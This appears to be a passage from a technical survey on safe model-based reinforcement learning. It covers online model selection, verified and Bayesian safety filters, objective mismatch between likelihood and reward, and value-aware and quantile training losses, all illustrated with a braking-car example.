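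Ghosh and Chowdhury (2022), in *Model Selection in Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximations*, use a local version of the separability assumption to select models for simpler problems without states. They acknowledge that this local version is strong when the unknown function is smooth, since even an arbitrary procedure could then find the right class. Ghosh and colleagues do not assume separability for environments whose dynamics are linear in known features.

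### Running weak candidates less often

Explore-Commit-Eliminate needs a regret bound for every learner, and theoretical bounds are usually much looser than a learner's real losses. Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2024), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, estimate these losses from the rewards instead. Their algorithm D³RB keeps an estimated coefficient $\hat d_i$ for each learner and always runs the one with the lowest value of

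$$\phi_i = \hat d_i\sqrt{n_i},$$

which estimates the reward that the learner has lost so far. After each run, the agent compares the learner's average reward with the best average among all the learners. If the gap is larger than $\hat d_i$ and noise can explain, the agent doubles $\hat d_i$. The learner then has to wait until the other learners' values of $\phi$ have caught up, but the agent never eliminates it. If two learners have coefficients of 1 and 4, the first gets 16 runs for each run of the second.

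This suits learners that start badly and improve later. It also lets the agent benefit from luck. A learner that explores too little sometimes finds the best policy quickly and sometimes gets stuck with a poor one. An agent with several such learners can favour whichever happens to do well, so Pacchiano and colleagues find that it can have lower expected regret than any single learner. For $M$ learners, their bound is proportional to

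$$d_* M\sqrt{T} + d_*^2\sqrt{MT},$$

where $d_*$ is the coefficient of the best learner, judged by its actual losses in that run.

*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) tested D³RB on deep reinforcement learning. In four Atari games, D³RB chose among three agents that used DQN, a model-free algorithm, with different network architectures. When trained alone, one network did best in every game, another was mediocre, and the third failed in almost all of them. Over three random seeds, D³RB reached about the same reward as the best network. The table shows how D³RB divided the training rounds among the networks.

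| Game | Mediocre network | Best network | Mostly failing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

In another test, D³RB and five other selectors chose among five step sizes for a simulated robot's learning algorithm. UCB, a standard selector that assumes each candidate's average reward stays fixed, led at first but then plateaued because it had committed to a step size that worked well only early in training. This agrees with earlier evidence that the best settings can change as an agent learns, although neither test involved a dynamics model.

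Afshar and Pacchiano also use D³RB to reduce the risk that learning fails because of a learner's random initial weights. If 30% of training runs fail for this reason, four independent copies will all fail with probability 0.8%. But the agent has to run the copies to find out which work, and the regret bound grows with their number.

### Why low regret does not prevent crashes

A few crashes barely affect regret over a long run. Suppose one learner always stops the car and earns a reward of 1, while a simpler learner always crashes and earns 0. If we set $R_i$ to 10 and both $C$ and the logarithms to 1, Explore-Commit-Eliminate would need more than 200 crashes to eliminate the simpler learner. D³RB would keep running the simpler learner, but less and less often. If D³RB's estimates were exact, there would be about 1,000 crashes in a million runs, consistent with regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

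A larger penalty for crashing does not solve this. The regret bounds require rewards to lie in a known range. If the penalty is 1,000 times as large, the range and the bound on the total loss both become about 1,000 times as large.

An agent that judges candidates only by their rewards can't avoid such experiments. Suppose an untried candidate either brakes better than the current one or crashes. If it is better and the agent never runs it, the agent loses some reward in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. To keep regret low in both cases, the agent has to run the candidate at least occasionally.

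It could do so behind a filter that blocks dangerous actions. The filter needs its own model, and a wrong model would make it block the wrong actions.

### Safe under every surviving model

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) give the filter a set of models. Each model consists of differential equations that describe the environment, a control program that restricts the agent's actions, and a proof that the program keeps the system safe if the equations are right. A theorem prover checks the proof.

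Engineers build the set by applying verification-preserving model updates to an initial model. Each update changes the equations, the control program and the proof together, so the new model is also proven safe. One update replaces an unknown braking force with a measured value. Another adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the safety margins to match, and a third replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle. Because new proofs take a lot of computation, engineers mostly apply the updates before the system runs.

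After each observed transition, a procedure called μlearning removes every model whose equations can't explain that transition. It then finds the actions that every remaining model's control program permits, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm picks one of them.

The safety proof assumes that the initial set contains an accurate model. No observation can contradict this model, so it always stays in the set. Every action must therefore satisfy the accurate model's control program, which keeps the system safe even if the agent never finds out which model is accurate. Engineers list the models one by one, whereas the Gaussian process methods derive them from a kernel and a norm bound.

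In the earlier example, friction is constant in model A and falls above 10 m/s in model B. While both models remain in the set, an agent moving at 20 m/s has to start braking at least 33.5 m from the wall, the distance needed under B. The practice stop from 15 m/s is safe under both models, and its result rules out at least one of them. If it rules out B, the agent may brake later from then on.

An active version of μlearning searches for such tests. Fulton and Platzer prove that its set of candidate models eventually shrinks to just the accurate one if, in every state, each wrong model can be ruled out by some action that is safe under all the models.

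They tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to its commands. The factor could change between episodes but not within one. During 1,000 training episodes, μlearning never crashed, while an earlier method by Fulton and Platzer crashed 204 times. μlearning also earned more reward. In this test, the set contained the true model, as the theorem requires.

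### Pessimism over a set of world models

Monitors that accept or reject a model are poorly suited to models that predict probabilities. If a model gives skidding a probability of 1%, neither a skid nor a clean stop proves it wrong. Bayesian agents instead give each model a weight. After each observation, they multiply each weight by the probability its model assigned to that observation, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

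Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that, at each step, adds models in order of decreasing weight until they cover a fraction $\rho$ of the total weight, such as 99%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent has a mentor, such as a driving instructor, who can choose actions for it. The agent also keeps weighted models of the mentor's behaviour. Before acting, it draws a world model and a mentor model at random according to their weights and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor takes over if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero.

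The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, let $w(m^*)$ be the initial weight of the true model $m^*$, and let $m_E$ be a copy of the true model in which the reward is zero forever once $E$ occurs. The weight of the copy is initially $c_E$ times that of the true model. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\rho}{c_E\,w(m^*)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might.

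The proof relies on $m_E$ and the true model making identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no data before then can change the ratio of their weights. If the weight of $m_E$ stays above $1-\rho$, the agent has to include it in the set, because the other models together hold less than a fraction $\rho$ of the weight. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor.

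The guarantee can still fail if misleading data push the true model's weight too low. This is unlikely, because under Bayes' rule the probability that the weight ever falls to $1/k$ of its initial value is at most $1/k$.

If the true model has weight $w(m^*) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.1$, a 99% guarantee requires $\rho = 0.99999$. If the agent first watches the mentor until that weight reaches 0.9, $\rho = 0.9991$ is enough.

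The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe they want to prevent. If a sufficiently simple program could detect it, the set of models contains a suitable $m_E$. For the same reason, the agent also avoids harmless events that have never happened, such as braking later than anyone has braked before.

A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. More generally, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the agent asks for help less and less.

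They give no limit on how long this takes. Regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments because these can contain traps, where a single action causes a permanent loss. The agent also takes too much computation to run unless its set of models is very simple.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, separate the safety check from the agent. Their guardrail estimates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm and rejects the action if the limit is too high. They compare the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can overrule that member, while using the highest probability of harm that any member predicts never underestimates the true risk. But implausible theories should count less than plausible ones, so the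 guardrail also needs to weight theories by plausibility.

In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the weight of the true model approaches 1 as data accumulate. For each action, the guardrail picks the model with the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. Once the true model has the most weight, another model can have a higher product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. The chosen model's prediction is therefore at least as high as the true probability. This bound holds after a finite number of observations, but the proof doesn't give the number.

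Data that an agent collects online are not independent, because each action depends on earlier results. The true model's weight may therefore never approach 1. For example, if the car never exceeds 10 m/s, the weights of A and B keep the same ratio. But the argument behind the guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's agent still applies, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model's weight never falls below $\delta$ times its initial value.

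Bengio and colleagues use this to decide which models the guardrail must consult. They sort the models by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the heavier models. If $\alpha < \delta\,w(m^*)$, the resulting set $M_\alpha$ contains the true model at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. The true probability of harm then satisfies

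$$P(\text{harm}\mid m^*) \le \max_{m\in M_\alpha} P(\text{harm}\mid m).$$

Suppose model A has a weight of 0.92 and model B a weight of 0.08, and the proposed action is to start braking from 20 m/s at 31 m from the wall. Model A predicts no crash, and model B predicts a certain crash. The weighted average crash probability is 8%, so a guardrail that averages the models and tolerates a 10% risk would allow the action. With equal initial weights of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05. Model B therefore stays in the set, and the guardrail that uses this set rejects the action.

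The researchers tested these guardrails on a game with ten possible actions per step and up to 25 steps per episode. Each action had a different average reward, which depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits. If the reward on any step exceeded a threshold, the game exploded and the episode ended. The agent started with equal weights on all 1,024 strings. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

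When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the models, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data was about as restrictive as the one with a low $\alpha$, although its assumptions did not hold in this game.

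With an initial weight of 1/1,024 on the true string, the theorem gives a 90% guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.0001, and it guarantees nothing if $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. The agent therefore had little or no proven protection at the settings that let it earn a reasonable reward.

Even a guardrail that used the true model allowed many deaths when it permitted a 10% risk of death per action. If every action carried that risk, the probability of dying within 25 steps would be 93%.

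### When every candidate is wrong

All these safety results assume that the set contains the true model. Suppose the car considers only A and B, but friction really falls faster than in B and reaches 0.4 at 20 m/s. The car then needs 36.7 m to stop from that speed. Under both models, it is safe to start braking 33.5 m from the wall, but if the car does so, it hits the wall at 6.6 m/s. The first moments of braking would contradict both models, but by then the car could no longer stop in time.

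A gentler test, from 15 m/s, would have exposed the problem. The car would have needed 17.6 m to stop, while A predicts 16.4 m and B predicts 17.2 m. μlearning would then remove both models, leaving the set empty. As Fulton and Platzer write the algorithm, it would then permit every action, because no model would remain to rule any out. A real system should treat an empty set as an alarm and switch to a backup policy.

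A Bayesian agent gives no such alarm, because it rescales the weights on its models to sum to 1 even if every model predicts badly. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the weight concentrates on the models closest to the truth. "Closest" refers to overall fit to the data, so such a model can still underestimate the risk of a rare action.

Cohen and Hutter suggest making the set so large that it almost certainly contains the true model, by including every probabilistic model that a computer could in principle approximate. Nobody can compute exactly with such a set. A large set also leaves less initial weight for each model. With 1,000 equally weighted models, a 99% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00001, and with a million, below 0.00000001. The guardrail then has to take into account extremely implausible models, including absurdly cautious ones.

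### When one candidate forbids everything

One model can rule out every action if the agent may only take actions that are safe under all the remaining models. Fulton and Platzer exclude this case by assuming that every state has at least one such action. The assumption can easily fail. Suppose one candidate model has a friction coefficient of 0.1 above 10 m/s, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 100 m left to stop. Under this model the car needs 160 m, so no action is safe.

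If the car starts from rest, it can rule out this candidate. Even with a friction of 0.1 above 10 m/s, it can stop from 11 m/s within 18 m. One such stop on a clear road shows that the friction is higher. But no safe test can rule out a candidate in which the brakes fail completely above 10 m/s. That candidate perfectly fits every stop from 10 m/s or less, so the car would never go faster than 10 m/s.

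Bayesian weights help against a candidate that wrongly predicts harm from safe actions. Suppose such a candidate starts with the same weight as the true model and predicts a 1% chance of immediate harm from every action. After 293 harmless actions, its share of the weight falls below 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.00001$, the guardrail has to consult it for 1,146 actions. If the guardrail's risk limit is below 1%, the agent can't take any of these actions itself. In the game with explosions, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every option.

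A mentor can supply the missing data. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands control to the mentor whenever its worst-case reward is zero, and each time the mentor acts without causing harm, models that predicted harm lose weight. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a mentor, but list excessive caution as an open problem. The mentor's actions provide no evidence against a model that predicts disaster only from actions the mentor never takes.

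Removing such models would also remove the protection they provide. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof depends on $m_E$, a model that predicts permanent loss from an event that has never happened. This model prevents the event if it would be a catastrophe, but if the event is harmless, the model is absurdly cautious and keeps the agent from improving. The data are the same in both cases until someone causes the event.

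Designers can give such models little initial weight, but a smaller $c_E$ loosens the guaranteed bound. They can also assume a limit on how abruptly the dynamics change. For the car, a limit on how fast friction can fall with speed would rule out sudden brake failure at 10 m/s and let the agent increase its speed in small steps. The designers would have to set this limit, a Lipschitz constant, correctly before the car's first fast stop.

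## Why does the most accurate model not give the best decisions?

The model class and the data limit how accurate a dynamics model can be. Within those limits, the training loss determines which errors remain. Most algorithms use a loss that rewards accurate predictions of the next state, regardless of how the agent will use them. If the model can't be accurate everywhere, a less accurate one may lead to better decisions.

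### What maximum likelihood guarantees

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the transitions that the agent has recorded. Maximum likelihood, the standard training method, picks the model that makes these records most probable:

$$\hat P = \arg\max_{P'\in\mathcal F}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in D}\log P'(s'\mid s,a).$$

If the model predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance, this amounts to minimizing the squared error.

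The method is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu,\; s'\sim P(s,a)}\big[\log P(s'\mid s,a) - \log \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

The first logarithm depends only on the environment, so the model with the highest expected likelihood also has the lowest KL divergence. Ross and Bagnell use this to connect training with control. Their bound on a policy's cost contains the L1 error $\varepsilon$, which the agent can't compute because it sees single next states and not their true distribution. But since

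$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

a model with a low KL divergence also has a low L1 error.

Because of the square root, this bound guarantees an L1 error of at most 0.01 only if the KL divergence is at most 0.00005. The agent also can't check whether the divergence is that small, because the first logarithm depends on the unknown dynamics. It can use the likelihood to tell which of two models is closer to the truth, but not how close either of them is.

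Prediction accuracy is an even weaker guide to good control if the model class is too small, because training then selects the model with the lowest average error, regardless of how much its remaining errors affect the agent's decisions. The average also depends on where the data come from. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 46 papers, quotes a bound that includes the divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy divergence of 0.01 adds more than 100 to the bound on the error, although no policy can have a discounted return above 20.

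Both problems appear if the car fits a constant friction coefficient to a road that follows model B, where friction is 0.7 up to 10 m/s and falls to 0.5 at 20 m/s. Suppose 95% of the records come from speeds below 10 m/s and 5% from about 20 m/s. The best fit is 0.69, which predicts a stopping distance from 20 m/s of 29.6 m, but the car needs 33.5 m. A coefficient of 0.61 would predict this distance to within 10 cm, but its mean squared error on the records is more than four times as large, so maximum likelihood fitting does not select it.

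### Likelihood and reward in experiments

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Objective mismatch arises because one optimization makes the model accurate, without taking reward into account, and another uses the model to earn reward.

They used PETS to train 1,000 models for CartPole and 2,400 for HalfCheetah. For each model, they measured the average reward over ten trials and the log-likelihood on three kinds of data: expert runs, PETS runs, and states and actions spread across the whole state space. The table shows the correlation between log-likelihood and reward.

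| Data used to measure likelihood | CartPole | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs of PETS | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the strongest correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation in reward unexplained. Some of this has causes other than the loss. Data from the whole state space overlap little with the data available to PETS, so distribution shift lowers the likelihood there. On HalfCheetah, the robot failed in some early trials and couldn't recover, which split the expert results into two clusters. In CartPole, the reward can't rise above about 180, so once a model is good enough to reach that level, greater accuracy doesn't increase the reward.

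A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Lambert and colleagues took a CartPole model that gave a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. They used a search algorithm to find changes that would lower the reward, with a large penalty for reducing the likelihood on validation data. The reward dropped to 98, while the log-likelihood rose slightly from 4.827. The actions planned with the two models looked similar except for a spike at step 25.

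This experiment shows that a model can assign high likelihood to the agent's own data and still be bad. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the search was designed to find one.

Ordinary training can also continue for too long. When Lambert and colleagues trained CartPole models on data from the whole state space, the reward peaked and later fell, although the validation loss was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the data. Training until the loss stopped improving would have missed the best controller.

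A better validation test can help a little. Planners compare whole trajectories, so Lambert and colleagues calculated the likelihood on stretches of a single trajectory instead of on randomly mixed transitions. The correlation between likelihood and reward rose from 0.34 to 0.36 on CartPole and from 0.49 to 0.63 on HalfCheetah (the 0.49 appears as 0.46 elsewhere in the paper). Using larger batches of mixed transitions was enough to raise the HalfCheetah correlation to 0.54.

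They also tried weighting each transition in the training loss in proportion to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from an expert's trajectory. This helped the agent learn CartPole from small data sets, but results varied more with large ones. Models trained only on points very close to the expert's trajectory did worse, because the planner sometimes strayed from it. The method also requires the optimal trajectory, which an agent learning a new task doesn't have.

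Weighting by reward would avoid that requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expect it to give the most weight to the wrong data. If the reward is highest near the goal, the model would become accurate there but remain poor in the states on the way. The car's model, for example, would be accurate for the last metre before the wall but poor at the point where the car has to start braking.

### Counting errors by their effect on value

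A value-aware loss counts an error by how much it changes the predicted future reward. Let $V(s')$ be the estimated total reward from state $s'$ onwards. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(s,a)}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P(s,a)}V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

For each state and action, a value-aware loss compares the next state's expected value under the true dynamics with its expected value under the model. The simulation lemma contains the same kind of difference.

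A small L1 error always keeps this difference small, as in the proof of the Batch bound, but the difference can also be small when the L1 error is large, because a model can predict the next state badly and still give an accurate estimate of that state's value. A value-aware loss therefore lets a limited model leave out whatever doesn't affect the value.

Suppose the car's camera also records the brightness of a video billboard, which varies by about 10 units around its average. In a tenth of a second of full braking, the car's speed falls by 0.59 m/s, give or take 0.1 m/s depending on the road. Each additional 1 m/s of speed lowers the value by 10, and the billboard's brightness doesn't affect it. The model can track only one of the two variables and predicts the average for the other.

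| Variable the model tracks | Squared prediction error | Value-aware loss |
|---|---|---|
| Billboard brightness | $0.1^2 = 0.01$ | $(10 \cdot 0.1)^2 = 1$ |
| Car speed | $10^2 = 100$ | 0 |

The squared error favours the billboard by a factor of 10,000, while the value-aware loss favours the speed.

Engineers could fix the problem in this example by rescaling both variables to the same variance. Rescaling is not enough if the billboard fills a thousand pixels of a camera image, because the squared error then gives each of those pixels as much weight as the car's speed.

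According to Wei and colleagues, Farahmand and co-authors proposed the first loss of this type in 2017. Because the true value function is unknown, the loss used the worst case over a set of value functions, which made it hard to optimize. A year later, Farahmand replaced the worst case with the agent's latest estimate of the value function.

### When the value function is still being learned

That solution is circular, because the agent needs the value function to train the model and needs the model to learn the value function. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) describes how this goes wrong in practice.

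A neural network assigns a value to every state, including states the agent has never visited, where the value may be meaningless. If an unexplored state happens to have the right value, the loss doesn't penalize the model for predicting it. Training can push predictions further into unexplored regions. When the value function next changes, the values there may jump, leaving predictions that seemed correct with very large errors.

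The shape of the value function can also make training unstable. For a pendulum that has to swing upright, the value function has two sharp ridges, and near them a tiny change in the prediction changes the loss greatly.

Their method, VaGraM (Value-Gradient weighted Model loss), uses the value function only near next states that the agent has observed. Around each observed next state $s'$, it approximates $V$ by a straight slope. For a prediction $\hat s'$, the loss is

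$$\sum_j \Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s')\Big)^2 (\hat s'_j - s'_j)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the state variables. This is an ordinary squared error in which each variable's weight is the squared slope of the value function. In the billboard example, the weights are 0 for brightness and 100 for speed.

VaGraM squares the effect of each variable's error on the value before adding the results, so the errors can't cancel. Suppose the value rises by 1 for each extra metre between the car and the wall and falls by 4 for each extra 1 m/s of speed. If the model overestimates the distance by 0.4 m and the speed by 0.1 m/s, the two effects on the value add up to zero. A value-aware loss would be zero, but VaGraM gives 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so training still moves both predictions towards what the car observed.

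Voelcker, Liao and colleagues tested the VaGraM loss by replacing maximum likelihood with it in MBPO. As they shrank the model on Hopper, performance with maximum likelihood quickly deteriorated, while performance with VaGraM stayed stable. They then added irrelevant variables with their own complicated dynamics to the state. Both versions got worse, but with 15 such variables VaGraM still kept the robot upright and moving forward a little, while maximum likelihood did no better than a random policy.

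VaGraM still depends on a reasonable estimate of the value function's slope. If the car has never been near a wall, its value function may not change with distance from the wall, and the loss then doesn't penalize errors in predicting that distance. The straight-line approximation is also unreliable when a prediction is far from the observed state.

### Randomness and calibration

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses another problem, which arises in random environments. The value-aware loss contains expected values, but the agent observes only one next state at a time. Practical algorithms therefore draw a next state from the model and compare its value with that of the observed state. On average, this adds the variance of the model's predictions to the loss, so the algorithm favours models that predict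 too little randomness.

Suppose a braking manoeuvre ends in a safe stop, with value 10, in 90% of cases and in a crash, with value 0, in the other 10%. The model only has to learn the probability of a safe stop. If it correctly learns 90%, its sampled outcome differs from the real one in 18% of cases, and the average squared difference in value is 18. If it predicts a safe stop every time, it is wrong in only 10% of cases and the average is 10, so minimising this loss favours the model that never predicts a crash.

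A loss is uncalibrated if minimizing it can select a model that does not minimize the intended loss. The 2025 paper proves that sampled value-aware losses are uncalibrated for models that predict probabilities, even when the data cover the states and actions well. Subtracting the model's variance, which the agent can estimate by sampling the model several times, corrects the loss. In the example, the variance is 9 for the correct model and 0 for the other. The corrected losses are 9 and 10, so minimizing the corrected loss selects the correct model.

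This correction isn't enough for MuZero, an algorithm known for playing Go, chess and shogi, which uses a similar loss to train the model and the value function together. MuZero's model is usually deterministic. With a random model, the loss compares a state drawn from the model with a different state that really occurred. If the agent trained only on the braking manoeuvre, it would assign the average value of 9 to both the safe stop and the crash, even with a perfect model. The paper recommends using the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary loss for the value function.

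They also prove that a deterministic model can predict the expected next value correctly in a random environment if the dynamics are continuous and the state space is connected. The model does this by predicting an intermediate state with the right value, which in the example would be a state with value 9, such as a stop uncomfortably close to the wall. This works for estimating average reward, but the agent can't learn from the model that one stop in ten ends in a crash.

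Researchers tested models trained with the corrected loss against models trained to minimize the KL divergence on 1,000 small random decision problems. They limited the models' capacity and varied how random the environments were. The corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error except in nearly deterministic environments. The tests measured only how well the agent estimated the value of a fixed policy when given the reward function.

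The larger tests used seven tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid but made less difference on the dog. The correction had a smaller effect when only the model used a value-aware loss. Probabilistic models did better on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic, while deterministic models did best on the humanoid. These tests compared value-aware losses with each other, so they don't show whether such losses work better than maximum likelihood.

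### Training the model and the policy together

Another response to objective mismatch is to give the model and the policy a single objective. Wei and colleagues describe Mismatched No More (MNM), which Eysenbach and co-authors introduced in 2022. Let $P$ be the distribution of trajectories that the policy produces in the real environment, $Q$ the distribution it produces in the learned model, and $R(\tau)$ the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, which must be positive. Then

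$$\log \mathbb{E}_{P}[R(\tau)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log R(\tau) + \log P(\tau) - \log Q(\tau)\big].$$

The left side is the logarithm of the real expected reward. MNM trains both the model and the policy to increase the right side, so any increase raises a lower bound on the real expected reward. The last two terms penalize trajectories that are more likely in the model than in reality, which prevents the policy from exploiting rewards that exist only in the model. The agent can't calculate the ratio of these two probabilities directly, so it trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones.

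The model that maximizes this objective is inaccurate by design. Suppose a manoeuvre has an equal chance of ending in a safe stop, with reward 1, or a crash, with reward 0.1. The real expected reward is 0.55, and its logarithm is −0.60. With an accurate model, the right side is −1.15. A model that predicts a 91% chance of a safe stop raises it to −0.60, the highest possible value. This optimism can speed up learning, but the agent can't use such a model to estimate the risk of a crash.

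In the experiments Wei and colleagues summarize, MNM often beat MBPO and SAC by a large margin on robot tasks with physical contact and rare rewards, such as opening a door. Its value estimates also remained stable, which suggests the policy wasn't exploiting model errors.

Optimal Model Design, by Nikishin and co-authors, computes the value function that results from a given model and adjusts the model until that value function fits real transitions. It beat maximum likelihood on CartPole and one harder task when the networks were small or the state contained irrelevant variables.

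### Looking several steps ahead

A multi-step loss keeps the goal of accurate prediction but extends it over a longer period. Starting from a recorded state, the model predicts the next $h$ states from its own earlier predictions, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{h} \|\hat s_{t+k} - s_{t+k}\|^2.$$

Suppose one model adds 0.1 m/s too much to the car's speed in every step, while another alternates between adding 0.1 m/s too much and 0.1 m/s too little. Their one-step errors are the same size, so both models have the same one-step loss. After 20 steps, the first model is off by 2 m/s but the second is exactly right, so the second has a lower multi-step loss.

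Wei and colleagues list multi-step losses as one remedy for inaccurate long-range predictions. Unlike MNM, these losses need no reward or value function, so the same model can serve several tasks. But they still weight errors about the billboard as heavily as errors about the speed. Designers can combine the two ideas, as MuZero does when it predicts values several steps ahead.

### Where likelihood still wins

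The advantage of value-aware losses mostly disappears when the model is large enough. Wei and colleagues report that with large networks, VaGraM converged to solutions similar to those from maximum likelihood. They also describe a loss that trains the model to predict the direction in which the policy should change. In a simple linear control problem, training with this loss was slower than with maximum likelihood and ended with lower performance. The loss did much better once the state contained irrelevant variables, but this advantage didn't carry over to simulated robots.

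Better data collection or weighting may also help more than changing how the loss measures errors. Transition Occupancy Matching keeps maximum likelihood but gives more weight to transitions that resemble those of the current policy. Wei and colleagues report that it performed significantly better than VaGraM in all but one of the environments tested.

Many successful algorithms combine a value-aware loss with a state-prediction loss. TD-MPC trains its model to predict rewards, values and its own internal representation of the next state, and it outperformed DreamerV3 on 104 control tasks. In the humanoid tests by Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, a value-aware loss achieved only trivial performance without an additional state-prediction loss. State prediction gives the model something useful to learn before the value function is reliable.

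There is also a theoretical argument for one-step likelihood. If the agent planned with every model consistent with the data, weighted by its probability, it would need no information beyond one-step transitions. Wei and colleagues note that planning this way is generally intractable.

Maximum likelihood has a further advantage when the task may change, because it doesn't depend on the reward. A value-aware model is suited only to the value functions it was trained on. Grimm and co-authors showed that requiring correct values for more policies and value functions shrinks the set of acceptable models, until only the true dynamics remain. A constrained MDP keeps the safety cost separate from the reward, so a model trained only on the value of the reward may leave out a variable that affects only the safety cost.

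## Can the loss make the model err on the safe side?

Likelihood, squared error and value-aware losses all average errors over the data, and most penalize overestimates and underestimates equally. A model with a low average loss can still be dangerous for three reasons.

Rare hazards contribute little to an average error. From 20 m/s, the braking car needs 29.2 m to stop if friction is 0.7 and 40.8 m if it is 0.5. Suppose one road in 1,000 has the lower friction. A model that predicts 29.2 m everywhere underestimates the stopping distance on that road by 11.7 m, but this adds only 0.14 m² to its mean squared error, less than the 0.25 m² added by random variation of half a metre in ordinary stops.

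The loss also penalizes harmless and harmful errors equally. Overestimating the stopping distance only makes the car stop early, but underestimating it by the same amount makes the car crash.

Finally, safety often depends on the largest error. Suppose one model underestimates the distance by 0.1 m on 99 stops in 100 and by 5 m on the remaining stop, while a second model is always wrong by 1 m. Their mean squared errors are 0.26 and 1. If the car keeps a margin of 2 m, it crashes once in 100 stops with the first model, despite the lower mean squared error, and never with the second.

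Designers can build caution into the model, by changing its training loss, or into the policy, by changing what the agent maximizes.

### Predicting a high quantile

Suppose friction is 0.7 on 90% of roads and 0.5 on the other 10%, and the car can't tell them apart before it brakes. The squared loss is lowest when the model predicts the average stopping distance, 30.3 m. A car that starts braking at that distance from the wall hits it at 10.1 m/s on the roads with friction 0.5.

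The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, charges different prices for the two kinds of error. For a true distance $y$ and a prediction $r$,

$$L_\tau(y,r) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-r) & \text{if } y > r,\\ (1-\tau)\,(r-y) & \text{if } y \le r. \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, each metre of underestimate adds 19 times as much to the loss as a metre of overestimate. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by $\tau$ per metre on every road where it was too short and increases it by $1-\tau$ per metre on every other road. The two effects balance when the prediction is long enough on a fraction $\tau$ of roads. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) states that the mean minimises the squared loss and the $\tau$-quantile minimises the quantile loss.

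| Predicted distance | Roads with a crash | Mean squared error | Quantile loss, $\tau = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.2 m | 10% | 13.6 | 1.11 |
| 30.3 m | 10% | 12.2 | 1.05 |
| 40.8 m | 0% | 122 | 0.52 |

Predicting 40.8 m makes the car stop 11.7 m too early on nine roads out of ten. The protection also ends abruptly as slippery roads become rarer. If only 4% of roads were slippery, the 95% quantile would be 29.2 m, and the car would crash on all the slippery ones. The quantile would stay the same if those roads were covered in ice, because it doesn't depend on how far the worst outcomes lie beyond it. A higher $\tau$ covers rarer hazards but needs more data, because at $\tau = 0.999$ only about one record in 1,000 lies above the quantile.

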